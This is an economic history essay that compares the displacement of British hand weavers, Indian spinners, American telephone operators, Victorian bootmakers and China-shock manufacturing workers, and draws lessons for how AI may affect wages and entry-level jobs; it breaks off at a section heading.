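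Allen calculates that, at the prices of the time, a mill needed looms running at 38 crossings a minute to earn a 15% return. If hand weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, their cloth would have been cheaper, and the mill would have needed looms running at about 64, a speed power looms didn't exceed until 1822. Because hand weavers were well paid, inventors could sell a poor machine and improve it later.

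Ulster's linen industry supports Allen's argument. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but Irish hand weavers cost about a shilling a day, and manufacturers kept employing them through the 1840s. Power looms spread after the Famine had reduced the workforce and wages had risen. The Famine changed much else in Ireland, so this is not a clean experiment, but his model predicts this timing.

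### Did the power loom cause the collapse in wages?

Hand weavers' average earnings fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Factory workers earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820, so hand weavers went from earning twice as much to earning a fifth less. (Acemoglu and Johnson put the 1820 gap at more than 25%, but their figures give 20%.) A parliamentary committee found that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

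There were too few power looms to explain the early part of the fall, though most accounts blame them. Britain had 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. If each loom in 1820 matched a hand weaver's speed and ran for 78 hours a week, while a hand weaver worked the 47.5 hours that Allen assumes, the looms would have done the work of about 23,000 hand weavers, when there were 240,000. E. P. Thompson similarly argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that weavers had lost their standing by 1813, before power looms were common.

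Crowding in the trade probably caused much of the early harm to hand weavers. There were 56,000 more of them in 1820 than in 1806, and nothing prevented newcomers from joining. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars made matters worse. When piece rates fell, many weavers worked 14 or 16 hours a day to make up their income, which put still more cloth on the market. Horses were different, because farmers sold those that no longer earned their keep.

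The power loom better explains why hand weavers' pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. The number of hand weavers then fell from 213,000 to 40,000 in seventeen years.

It is harder to explain why so many hand weavers stayed in the trade for so long. The historian David Landes thought they were unwilling to give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. That was probably true of some, but cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, often preferred women and children, and could not have hired most of the men who wove by hand. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* adds that no other industry was booming, least of all in Lancashire,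 where many hand weavers lived.

### How output can rise while wages fall

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the weavers' losses by distinguishing average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, from marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker adds. An employer will pay no more than that added output is worth to hire the worker. The two measures often rise together, but a machine that replaces workers can raise average productivity while lowering marginal productivity.

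Suppose a district has 100 workers. Sixty weave by hand, and each makes one piece of cloth a week, worth 20 shillings after the cost of yarn. The other 40 work on farms, where the last worker hired adds 20 shillings' worth of grain a week. Everyone earns 20 shillings a week.

Mills then open with looms that let one worker make five pieces a week. The price of cloth, again after subtracting the cost of yarn, falls to 10 shillings and sales rise to 100 pieces, which takes only 20 workers. The other 40 weavers look for farm work. Farms can take them, but with twice as many people on the same land, the last worker adds only 10 shillings' worth of grain, assuming grain prices don't change. Farmers won't pay more than that, and the mills don't have to, because their workers have nowhere better to go.

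The district now produces more cloth and grain with the same 100 workers, but wages have halved. The new wage of ten shillings still buys one piece of cloth, because cloth is cheaper, but only half as much grain.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity leads to more hiring elsewhere only if new tasks emerge or industries that complement the automated one expand. Suppose a new railway had hired the 40 displaced weavers at 20 shillings. The farms would not have become crowded, and wages would have stayed the same. The mills could also have paid 20 shillings. Each mill worker brings in 50 shillings, so if the loom, building and coal cost 30, 20 are left for wages.

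Wages also depend on bargaining power. At a wage of 10 shillings, the mill owner in the example keeps another 10 per worker after covering all costs. A union might win some of that for the mill workers, at least until competing mills forced the price of cloth down further, but it would not help the farm workers.

This account fits both waves of machinery fairly well. Mechanised spinning raised weavers' pay because it complemented weaving, which people still did by hand. When the power loom came, spinning was already mechanised, and cheaper cloth didn't free up enough spending to create many jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson find few new tasks before the railways of the 1830s, and not many until after 1850. Workers also had little bargaining power. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824, fewer than 10% of adult men could vote before 1832, and mill owners informally agreed not to hire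 workers who had left nearby mills.

Railways, legal unions and a wider vote all came within a few decades of one another, so the British record can't show how much each contributed to the later rise in wages.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and admitted that he had changed his mind. He now argued that a machine could increase a country's net revenue, meaning profits and rents, and still leave some of its people without work, because an employer who spent money on building the machine might have less left for wages. In a letter that year he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there "would be no demand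 for labour".

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress persuaded Ricardo. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, and in August that year cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester. Many of them were angry about weavers' pay. The charge killed up to 18 people and became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The evidence that these events changed Ricardo's mind is circumstantial. His argument closely resembles one that the economist John Barton had put to him in 1817, which he rejected at the time. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth read the chapter less gloomily. They think Ricardo expected higher productivity to eventually raise savings and the demand for labour.

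### Luddites and factory discipline

Spinners and their neighbours broke spinning machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced people. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire soon joined them. The knitters complained that employers were using the frames, which were not new, to make shoddy goods and to avoid paying trained workers the customary rates. The government sent thousands of troops, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

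Thompson argued that the workers were defending more than their pay. In a weaver's cottage, children wound thread and checked the cloth for faults, a wife might take a turn at the loom, and the family chose when to eat. Weavers sold cloth rather than their time. In a mill they would become "hands", working under an overseer for hours set by someone else, and Thompson wrote that they resisted this until they were too poor to hold out.

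He may have made the cottage sound too pleasant, since the father usually ran it and the children had no say. But his account helps explain why some weavers refused better-paid factory work, and wage figures alone don't measure this loss. Living conditions in the mill towns were also terrible. In parts of Manchester, more than 7,000 people shared 33 privies.

### Engels' pause

How British workers as a whole fared is less certain. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described English workers as poor amid rapid growth. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

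Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. After 1800 the new technology needed mills, machines and towns, so investors could earn more. Profits grew from about 20% of national income to over 40%, and labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. Because Britain's savings came largely from profits, investment grew too. By mid-century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise with productivity. Population growth made the shortage worse, since every additional worker needed equipment. When Allen runs his model without population growth, wages hardly lag behind output. *When Did Growth Begin?* also attributes wage stagnation to population growth.

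His explanation differs from Acemoglu and Johnson's in a way that matters for AI. In Allen's model, the pause ends by itself once investment catches up, and the model tracks wages fairly closely until 1913 without including unions or voting reform. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that wages rose because technology began to create new tasks and workers gained political power. The fit does not refute them, because the model assumes that wages follow marginal productivity, so it cannot show whether bargaining had an effect.

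Other economists doubt that there was much of a pause. The historian Gregory Clark finds that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Allen's figure is 25%. They use similar figures for money wages, so nearly all the difference comes from prices, especially for bread. Clark at first assumed that bread and flour made up 18.5% of a working family's spending, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Allen used 28.5%. Clark later raised his figure to about 30%, but he still estimates the price of bread from the price of wheat, although records of shop prices are plentiful. Allen seems to have the stronger case, and even Clark's series shows some pause.

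Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, raises a different objection. He accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker but, in the later journal version, finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of what workers bought, such as food, rose relative to those of what they made, such as cloth. Employers would then have paid out about the same share of their revenue in wages, but the wages would have bought less. Crafts advises economists who want an example of labour-saving technology reducing labour's share to look elsewhere.

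ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours new technology, uses Crafts's figures to argue that workers gained little because productivity grew slowly. Output per worker rose by 16% between 1770 and 1820, and wages rose by 12%. Productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year until 1830. If AI raised productivity much faster, there would be more to share, but the figures don't show that workers would receive it.

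This dispute is about averages and does not change the conclusion for hand weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 on either Allen's prices or Clark's. Building labourers in Lancashire earned about the same as hand weavers in 1770, but three or four times as much as the remaining hand weavers by the middle of the nineteenth century.

### India

Before spinning was mechanised, Indian spinners had a reputation as the most productive in the world, and they made the finest yarn. In the early 1700s the British wool and silk industries persuaded Parliament to protect them by restricting imports of Indian cotton cloth, and the restrictions helped a British cotton industry grow.

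The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, took control of Bengal after 1757 and so ruled the weavers it bought cloth from. It lent them money in advance and required them to deliver to the Company before selling to anyone else, which left them less able to bargain even while foreign demand was strong. When British mills learned to make similar cloth more cheaply, India lost its buyers in Britain and then in other countries. In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, and British cloth began to arrive there in large quantities. The Crown replaced the Company as ruler in 1858, but duties on British cloth were still low or zero.

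Economists call the resulting loss of industrial work deindustrialisation. Amiya Bagchi made the best-known estimate in 1976, for a group of districts in Bihar, in eastern India. He compared Francis Buchanan-Hamilton's survey of 1809–13 with the 1901 census and found that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from about 18.6% to 8.5%. The historian Marika Vicziany objected that Buchanan-Hamilton's numbers were too rough to compare this way. Many of the people he counted were women who spun part-time, so the fall in full-time work was probably smaller. Their earnings may still have been important to their families, as in Britain.

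David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue in a 2008 article that India's deindustrialisation began before British factories mattered much. As the Mughal Empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, grain became expensive, weavers needed higher money wages to eat, and Indian cloth lost some of its price advantage. They attribute the losses from about 1810 to 1860 mainly to British machines and cheaper shipping. According to estimates they collect, imports supplied about 5% of the cotton cloth used in India in the early 1830s and around 60% by the late 1870s.

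The economic historian Tirthankar Roy accepts that machine-made yarn largely destroyed hand spinning in India but shows that hand weaving survived. Machine-made yarn, first imported and later also from Indian mills, made weavers' materials cheaper, as it had in Lancashire in the 1780s. Many weavers specialised in saris with woven borders and other cloth that mills could not make cheaply in small quantities, and some adopted better looms. Hand weavers still made roughly a quarter of the cloth that Indians used in the 1930s. Allen's estimate of a British hand weaver's working day relies partly on a 1942 Indian government report on hand looms.

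Low wages may help explain the difference. By Allen's reasoning about Ulster, a power loom has to be much faster to pay for itself where weavers earn little. The survival of hand weaving is weak evidence that weavers prospered, since a weaver with no other work may accept almost any price. Roy's evidence rules out the claim that British cloth wiped out Indian weaving, but it does not show that the remaining weavers were as well off as they would have been without the imports.

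### Gains in another country

The factories, profits and new jobs were in Britain, which was an important difference for people in India. In the worked example, a railway could save the district's wages by hiring displaced weavers, but a new employer in Manchester could not help a spinner in Bihar. British mill owners and workers also spent most of their income in Britain, so Indian villages gained few customers from the boom. American manufacturing towns later had the same problem with factories in China. Indians did gain from cheaper cloth, and weavers from cheaper yarn. By the mid-1850s investors in Bombay were building cotton mills, but these came decades after the first losses and employed far fewer people than hand spinning had.

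British workers also gained some influence over their government, although too late to save the hand weavers. Parliament gave Manchester its first seats in 1832, limited child labour in factories in 1833 and in 1846 removed the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Indians had no vote in the Parliament that ultimately governed them, while Lancashire mill owners had growing influence there. The colonial government abolished the remaining duties on British cotton cloth in 1882. It brought them back in the 1890s because it needed the revenue, but it also taxed cloth from Indian mills so that Lancashire would not be at a disadvantage.

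An independent government might have protected the spinners for a while, as Britain had protected its own textile workers from Indian competition, but it would not necessarily have done so. The Ottoman Empire, which was never a British colony, agreed in 1838 to keep its tariffs low and also lost much of its hand spinning and weaving to imports. A high tariff would also have raised the price of cloth for poor buyers and of yarn for weavers. Colonial rule probably made the losses larger and ruled out most remedies, but cheap machine-made yarn would have reached India under almost any government.

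### Inferences for AI

Ricardo's first opinion was a reasonable inference from the evidence he had. The Hammonds wrote that many economists had seen trade absorb the displaced spinners and concluded that all machinery would be equally painless. Those economists were wrong about many of the spinners, and the power loom later displaced hand weavers too. Today's re-employment argument rests on more cases, but it is the same kind of inference and can fail in the same way if AI automates the work that displaced people would otherwise move into.

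Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that AI may raise productivity without raising wages, especially if employers use it mainly to replace and monitor people. The history of the hand weavers is strong evidence that this can happen to a large occupation for longer than a working life. It is weaker evidence for their more hopeful claim that societies can choose technology that creates tasks for people. Technology did later create such tasks, but that does not show that anyone in 1810 could have steered it that way.

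The economist David Autor hopes that AI will let people without advanced degrees do more expert work. Knowable Magazine reports his example of health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound who obtained high-quality images with an AI tool. In 1780 cotton spinners made a similar case to Parliament for the spinning jenny, a machine small enough for a cottage. They said the jennies were in the hands of the poor, while the larger patented machines were mostly in the hands of the rich. The jenny made home spinners far more productive, but factories overtook it within a generation. AI already helps the health workers in Autor's example, but the jenny's history is a reason not to assume that the benefit will last.

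Ormerod's City AM article, *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution*, stresses the unrest. He notes that law firms are already cutting support staff as they adopt AI, and he wants governments to plan now for large redundancies. The weavers' history supports planning, because the weavers had already lost their savings and bargaining power by the time power looms were numerous. Schneider and Humphries would add that such plans should cover people who work part-time or informally, whom official figures may miss. Nobody measured the hand spinners' losses systematically until more than two centuries after the first spinning mills opened.

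British wages eventually rose with productivity while mechanisation continued, whether Allen or Acemoglu and Johnson are right about the reason, so this history doesn't show that wages would stay low for good. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, doubts that AGI would allow the same recovery, because it could do any cognitive task and might leave few jobs that only people could do. The cotton industry can't settle that question, because its machines always needed people to run them. In 1862, after some ninety years of mechanisation, British cotton mills still employed 452,000 people.

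## Telephone operators and Victorian bootmakers

Economists have followed individual workers from one census to the next in two later cases, whereas the yearly totals for British cotton show only how many people did each job, not what became of individual weavers. American telephone companies replaced most of their local operators with dialling equipment between 1920 and 1940 in the cities that adopted it, and English bootmaking moved from hand craft to factories between the 1850s and 1911. Neither change caused lasting mass unemployment. Many operators lost their jobs and did worse afterwards. Most bootmakers already in the trade kept their jobs, but young men stopped joining it.

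### Why AT&T replaced its operators

Before callers could dial numbers themselves, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. Nearly all the operators were white, American-born women, and most were under 26. The company hired no Black operators until after 1940. About 4% of working women in that group were operators in 1920, but up to 40% of operators left each year, so a much larger share did the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, put that share at about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900.

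They conclude that AT&T automated because its network was growing. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 and 10,000 have about 50 million. As the network grew, operators had to learn more switchboard positions, and each call needed more operators. With a dial telephone, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they connected the line. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended the system for large cities, expecting it to cut the number of operators there by up to 80%.

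What the case can show depends on why AT&T automated. If it had automated wherever workers were scarce, displaced operators would have found new jobs easily because of that scarcity. Feigenbaum and Gross find that a city's population explains the timing of its switch much better than any other factor they measured, and that adjusting for expected local job growth doesn't change their results.

### Comparing cities

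Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the switch, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, where everyone usually switched at once. Of these 2,846 cities, 261 had a cutover by 1940.

The timing of the switch to dial telephones was sometimes close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. For those fourteen years, Lowell gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the dial.

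To study later cohorts, Feigenbaum and Gross use successive censuses to compare women aged 16 to 25 in cities before and after a cutover with women of the same age in cities that had not switched. They allow for differences in city size. Before the cutovers, employment, marriage and school enrolment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

Following the existing operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages, to trace 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched most of them with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood. The effect of a cutover is then:

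(operators − neighbours, in cities with a cutover) − (operators − neighbours, in cities without one)

Comparing operators with their neighbours removes the effect of anything that happened to all working women in a city, such as a factory closing, and comparing across cities removes the effect of anything that happened to operators everywhere, such as leaving work to raise children. The family trees covered only about a third of operators, so Feigenbaum and Gross gave extra weight to women from underrepresented groups. A cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being traced.

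### The women who lost their jobs, and those who came later

Women who were operators at one census, and whose city had a cutover before the next census ten years later, were less likely than operators elsewhere to still have the same job at the second census, and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry, and older women were especially likely to have left the workforce.

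High turnover probably protected operators less than the average rate suggests. If 40% of them left each year and the company hired nobody, half would be gone in about sixteen months and 80% in just over three years, roughly the time it took to prepare an exchange. But the 40% average probably combines many women who stayed briefly with a smaller number who stayed for years. Telephone work was one of the few careers open to women, and Feigenbaum and Gross think losing it hurt those who would have chosen to stay.

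The number of operator jobs for young women fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a cutover, but the employment rate of young women who came later did not fall. More of them worked as typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about the same, or in restaurants and other food service, which paid less. The limited wage data show no sign that pay fell as a result.

National totals hid most of this. The table uses Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts, in thousands.

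| Year | Young white American-born women at telephone companies | All other operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 52 | 21 | 2 |
| 1920 | 92 | 42 | 6 |
| 1930 | 108 | 74 | 23 |
| 1940 | 42 | 110 | 41 |

Between 1930 and 1940 the total fell by only 5%, while the number in the first column fell by 61%. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed an operator, and companies preferred experienced women for this more complex work. Hotels, hospitals and large firms were also hiring operators for their own switchboards. The number of older operators could grow even as cities that switched to dial lost operators, because 40% of AT&T's telephones still had no dial in 1940.

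The new jobs for young women are the most encouraging part of the study. Dialling itself created few of these jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross infer, largely by ruling out other explanations, that employers found new work for young women once more of them were available. This is the reinstatement effect that Han described.

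One reason for caution is that the lost jobs were only about 2% of young women's employment in these cities, so even if nothing had replaced them, the share of young women with a job would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Another is that offices were expanding across the country. About 20% of working women outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did in 1950. Comparing cities can separate the effect of a cutover from this national boom, but it can't show how young women would have fared without the boom. Feigenbaum and Gross find that job losses tended to outweigh new jobs in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had weakened demand.

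### The bootmakers

England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Many knew the whole craft, from cutting the leather to attaching the sole. Women called binders sewed the upper parts by hand until manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to leather. Organised workers kept the machine out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858. A worker using the new methods could produce more than four times as much as before. Boots became cheaper, people bought more of them, and the industry still employed about 213,000 people in 1911.

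For her doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), the economic historian Hillary Vipond used machine learning to sort the occupations recorded in British censuses from 1851 to 1911 by the tasks people did. She finds that while the total held steady, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. About a third of the craft jobs remained. Employers now wanted machinists, riveters and machine operators, as well as more foremen, clerks and accountants.

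Vipond then traced individuals between censuses and found that existing bootmakers, particularly men, were rarely displaced. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

Some arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose bootmakers worked for forty years and their ages were evenly spread, so that one in forty retired each year. With no recruits, retirement alone would have cut the workforce by two-thirds in about 27 years, and the craft had up to sixty years to shrink that much. If the same number of jobs had disappeared in ten years, only a quarter of the original workforce would have retired, and more than 40% would have had to find other work.

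This also explains why counting lost jobs can exaggerate the number of people who lost one. In a preliminary article with the same title as her thesis, Vipond (2020) estimated that 110,000 male bootmakers had been displaced and about 30,000 women had become unemployed. Once she linked the records, she found that most of the men had not been pushed out.

The evidence is less reassuring for women. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. Sewing machinists were also mostly women, but their jobs were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, so a binder from elsewhere would have had to move to get one. The two counties each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers while bootmaking jobs declined in the rest of the country.

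Although total employment in bootmaking held steady, England's population roughly doubled between 1851 and 1911, so the trade's share of the country's workers fell by about half. A larger share of each new generation had to find other work. Vipond's job counts don't show what the young men who stayed out of the trade earned instead.

American shoemakers fared worse under similar technology. *Machines Eating Men* (2023) studies the McKay stitcher, which let less-skilled workers replace artisans. Shoemakers more exposed to it left traditional shoemaking for lower-paid work, and their children entered lower-income occupations. Mechanising a trade can therefore harm both existing workers and their children, even when demand for the product is growing.

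In the abstract of her later paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), Vipond attributes the English bootmakers' protection to slow adoption and lasting demand for their skills. The telephone operators' case is consistent with this. Dialling took almost sixty years to reach the whole Bell network, but it reached each city's operators in a single day. For someone already in the job, the speed of the change at her own workplace mattered more than the national average, while people choosing an occupation depended on whether other employers were hiring.

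### Young workers and AI

Research on AI and jobs has found the clearest signs of harm among people starting their careers. The Conversation reports an estimate that entry-level employment in American fields exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by roughly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same fields grew. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 19% below that of their peers. It doesn't find a similar loss across the workforce.

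Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. *Young people are falling behind but not because of AI* cites a report by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who tried five measures of exposure to AI and found no meaningful effect on American employment between 2022 and 2025. It also cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that from June 2023 unemployment among young workers rose most in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as construction. Infobae, an Argentine news site, notes that American graduates were already struggling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

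Tedeschi's finding counts against blaming AI for young people's difficulties in general, but it may not capture a fall in hiring. American statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never been hired as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, and if she takes a restaurant job and loses it, she counts as an unemployed restaurant worker.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's launch. They find that employers reorganised tasks and that people who adopted AI moved into higher-paid occupations, but too few moved to change average earnings. An average this close to zero could still hide a large loss for beginners, who are a small part of the workforce. The data also predate the much more capable systems of 2026.

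The Spectator's *Is AI really taking young people's jobs?* (2026) reports that the job site Adzuna listed 8,383 graduate vacancies in Britain in June 2026, down 46% in a year and 84% from their peak in 2017. The peak came five years before ChatGPT, so something else may have started the decline. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who were not working, studying or training stayed at 13%.

Remote work is another possible cause. From 2020 it spread through many of the same office occupations that AI affects, and beginners are harder to train remotely. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare in-person jobs that are exposed to AI with remote jobs that AI does badly. There is now good reason to think that young people's employment has fallen behind in exposed occupations, but researchers agree much less on how much of the gap AI caused.

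### Why this is not the operators' pattern

A cutover harmed women already working as operators, but those who came later found other work at about the same rate as before. In the American estimates for AI, older workers in exposed occupations are gaining jobs while young people are missing out, which is closer to what happened in English bootmaking. Vipond concludes that policy in such cases should focus on creating opportunities for young people rather than retraining displaced workers.

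But young men could stay out of the boot craft without harming its future customers, because factories were replacing the craft, and a typist in 1930 did not need to have been a telephone operator first. Employers still want experienced software developers and lawyers, however, and those people have to start as juniors. In *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, Soundararajan describes the usual bargain, in which beginners do routine tasks in return for training. AI is taking over many of those tasks.

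### What would close the gap

Young people who can't enter an exposed occupation need others that are growing and open to beginners. For young women who could no longer become telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s, the main alternative at similar pay was office work. AI can now do much of that work, so the alternative today would have to be work that AI does badly or that does not exist yet.

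*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear in the figures before job creation. It finds that each year's new American firms from 1978 to 1993 kept about 80% of their initial employment over their first five years. If new firms do much of the hiring, studies of existing employers will capture the losses first. That is a reason not to assume that an early fall in employment is permanent, but it does not show that new jobs will come. In the model in *Too Fast to Adjust*, faster adoption overwhelms a limited number of retraining places and permanently drives more people out of the workforce, even if the final level of automation is the same.

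Employers would also need a reason to keep training beginners. Suppose a firm pays a beginner $50,000 a year for routine work worth $50,000, so her training costs it nothing. AI then does the same work for $10,000. If her pay stays the same, the firm now spends $40,000 a year on training her, or $120,000 over three years. Once trained, she brings in $30,000 a year more than her salary, so she has to stay four more years for the firm to recover its money. If a rival hires her after two, the firm has lost $60,000.

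A shortage of experienced staff would not necessarily solve this. It would make trained people more valuable, but rivals would offer them more to leave. The beginner could pay for her own training by accepting $10,000 a year, though few people could live on that without family support. Employers could share the cost through apprenticeships, or governments could subsidise it. AI might also make training faster. If training took one year instead of three, the firm would spend $40,000 and recover it in sixteen months.

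The shortage would also develop slowly. If careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, a profession that stopped hiring beginners today would still have three-quarters of its members in ten years. An employer who expects AI to do the experienced work by then has little reason to train anyone now. If that expectation is wrong, the employer will need experienced workers, and nobody will have trained them.

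## American manufacturing towns after Chinese import competition

Between 1991 and 2007, annual American imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion in 2007 dollars, and the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. Most economists expected displaced workers to find other jobs fairly easily. "We thought we could handle moving a couple of million manufacturing workers", the economist Gordon Hanson later told the public radio programme Planet Money.

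David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American manufacturing towns adjusted badly to Chinese import competition. Like the Indian spinners, workers in these towns were competing with factories in another country, but this time researchers had detailed records of jobs, pay and benefits. Their work on the "China shock" has become a standard reference in the debate about AI, cited by both optimists and pessimists.

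### Comparing one town with another

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports by the industries it already had. For each industry, they multiplied the rise in American imports from China by the zone's share of the country's workers in that industry. They then added up the results and divided the total by the number of workers in the zone.

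Suppose a zone has 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 make furniture, and those 10,000 are 2% of the country's 500,000 furniture workers. If yearly furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion, the zone's share of the increase is $200 million, so its exposure is $2,000 per worker. A zone of the same size with 1,000 furniture workers has an exposure of $200 per worker.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything. In a housing boom, Chinese and American furniture makers might both sell more, which would make imports look harmless. To avoid this problem, Autor and his co-authors used an instrument, meaning something that predicts American imports from China but should not affect American jobs in any other way. They chose the growth of Chinese imports, industry by industry, in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Denmark. Those imports would grow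 if Chinese factories improved, but not because of an American housing boom. The estimated effect on manufacturing employment was more than three times as large with the instrument as without it.

The method fails if something else affected the same industries in all the rich countries at once. Demand for computers rose everywhere, but leaving computers out made the estimated effect slightly larger. Automation is harder to rule out. If new machines were already weakening furniture and clothing makers across the rich world, the rise in imports could be partly a result of their decline. Autor and his co-authors controlled for routine work, which is easier to automate, but admitted that this did not settle the question. They also showed that the zones China later hit hardest were not losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s, and were losing them at most slightly faster than other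 zones in the 1980s.

### Jobs, wages and the years after 2010

An extra $1,000 of imports per worker was roughly the difference between a heavily exposed zone and a lightly exposed one in 2000–07. Over a decade, it had these effects:

- The number of manufacturing workers fell by 4.2%.
- The share of working-age people with any job fell by 0.77 percentage points, and by 1.11 points among people who had never been to college.
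- Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8%.

About three-quarters of the fall in employment came from people leaving the workforce rather than looking for another job. Roughly one in ten of those who lost work ended up on federal disability insurance. Spending on disability benefits in the affected zones rose over thirty times as much as spending on the programme Congress created for workers displaced by trade.

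Pay fell in shops, building firms and other local businesses, which had fewer customers and more job applicants. It did not measurably fall in the remaining manufacturing jobs, perhaps because factories laid off their lowest-paid workers first.

The rapid growth in China's share of the American market ended in about 2010, so later data show whether the towns recovered. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the zones more exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment and lower incomes per person in 2019. Only immigrants and American-born people aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. Cheaper goods made up for the lost income in most places, but 82 zones with 6.3% of the population were worse off even on a generous estimate of what shoppers saved, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the paper by Stanford's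 SCCEI.

Two zones in North Carolina show why the effects varied so much. North Hickory, a furniture-making area, and Raleigh-Cary were both among the most exposed 5% of zones. But in 2000, 43% of working-age people in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary. Across the country, zones with few graduates lost jobs both inside and outside manufacturing. In zones with more graduates, the employment rate eventually recovered, largely because many people moved away.

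American policy may have made things worse. In *Comments and Discussion*, a response to the paper, Bertrand (2021) points out that the United States spent 0.1% of GDP on helping people into work in 2017, compared with an average of 0.65% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She adds that many of the layoffs coincided with the recession of 2007–09. People who lose their jobs in a mass layoff when unemployment is above 8% lose about twice as much income over the next twenty years as those laid off when it is below 6%.

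### The towns recovered, but many workers did not

Data on places can't show whether the people who lost work are the ones who found it again. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) followed individual workers and found that they were mostly different people.

By 2013, growth in other kinds of work had replaced the manufacturing jobs that exposed zones had lost to the shock, and after that these zones added jobs faster than others did. The new jobs were mainly in shops, health care, schools and restaurants. They went disproportionately to women, graduates, American-born Hispanic people, immigrants, and young people who had still been at school when the shock began. About two-thirds of the overall growth was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of American wages. The population grew faster than the number of jobs, so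 the share of people in work stayed low. (The role of immigrants is uncertain, because the 2021 paper found that exposed zones had lost foreign-born residents relative to other zones.)

Few of the original manufacturing workers moved into these jobs. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, though their pay grew more slowly, and some stopped working. The original workers also became less likely to leave the area than similar workers elsewhere. More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the industry, as in English bootmaking. But existing workers in the American towns suffered too, particularly those on low pay.

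### One million jobs or four million?

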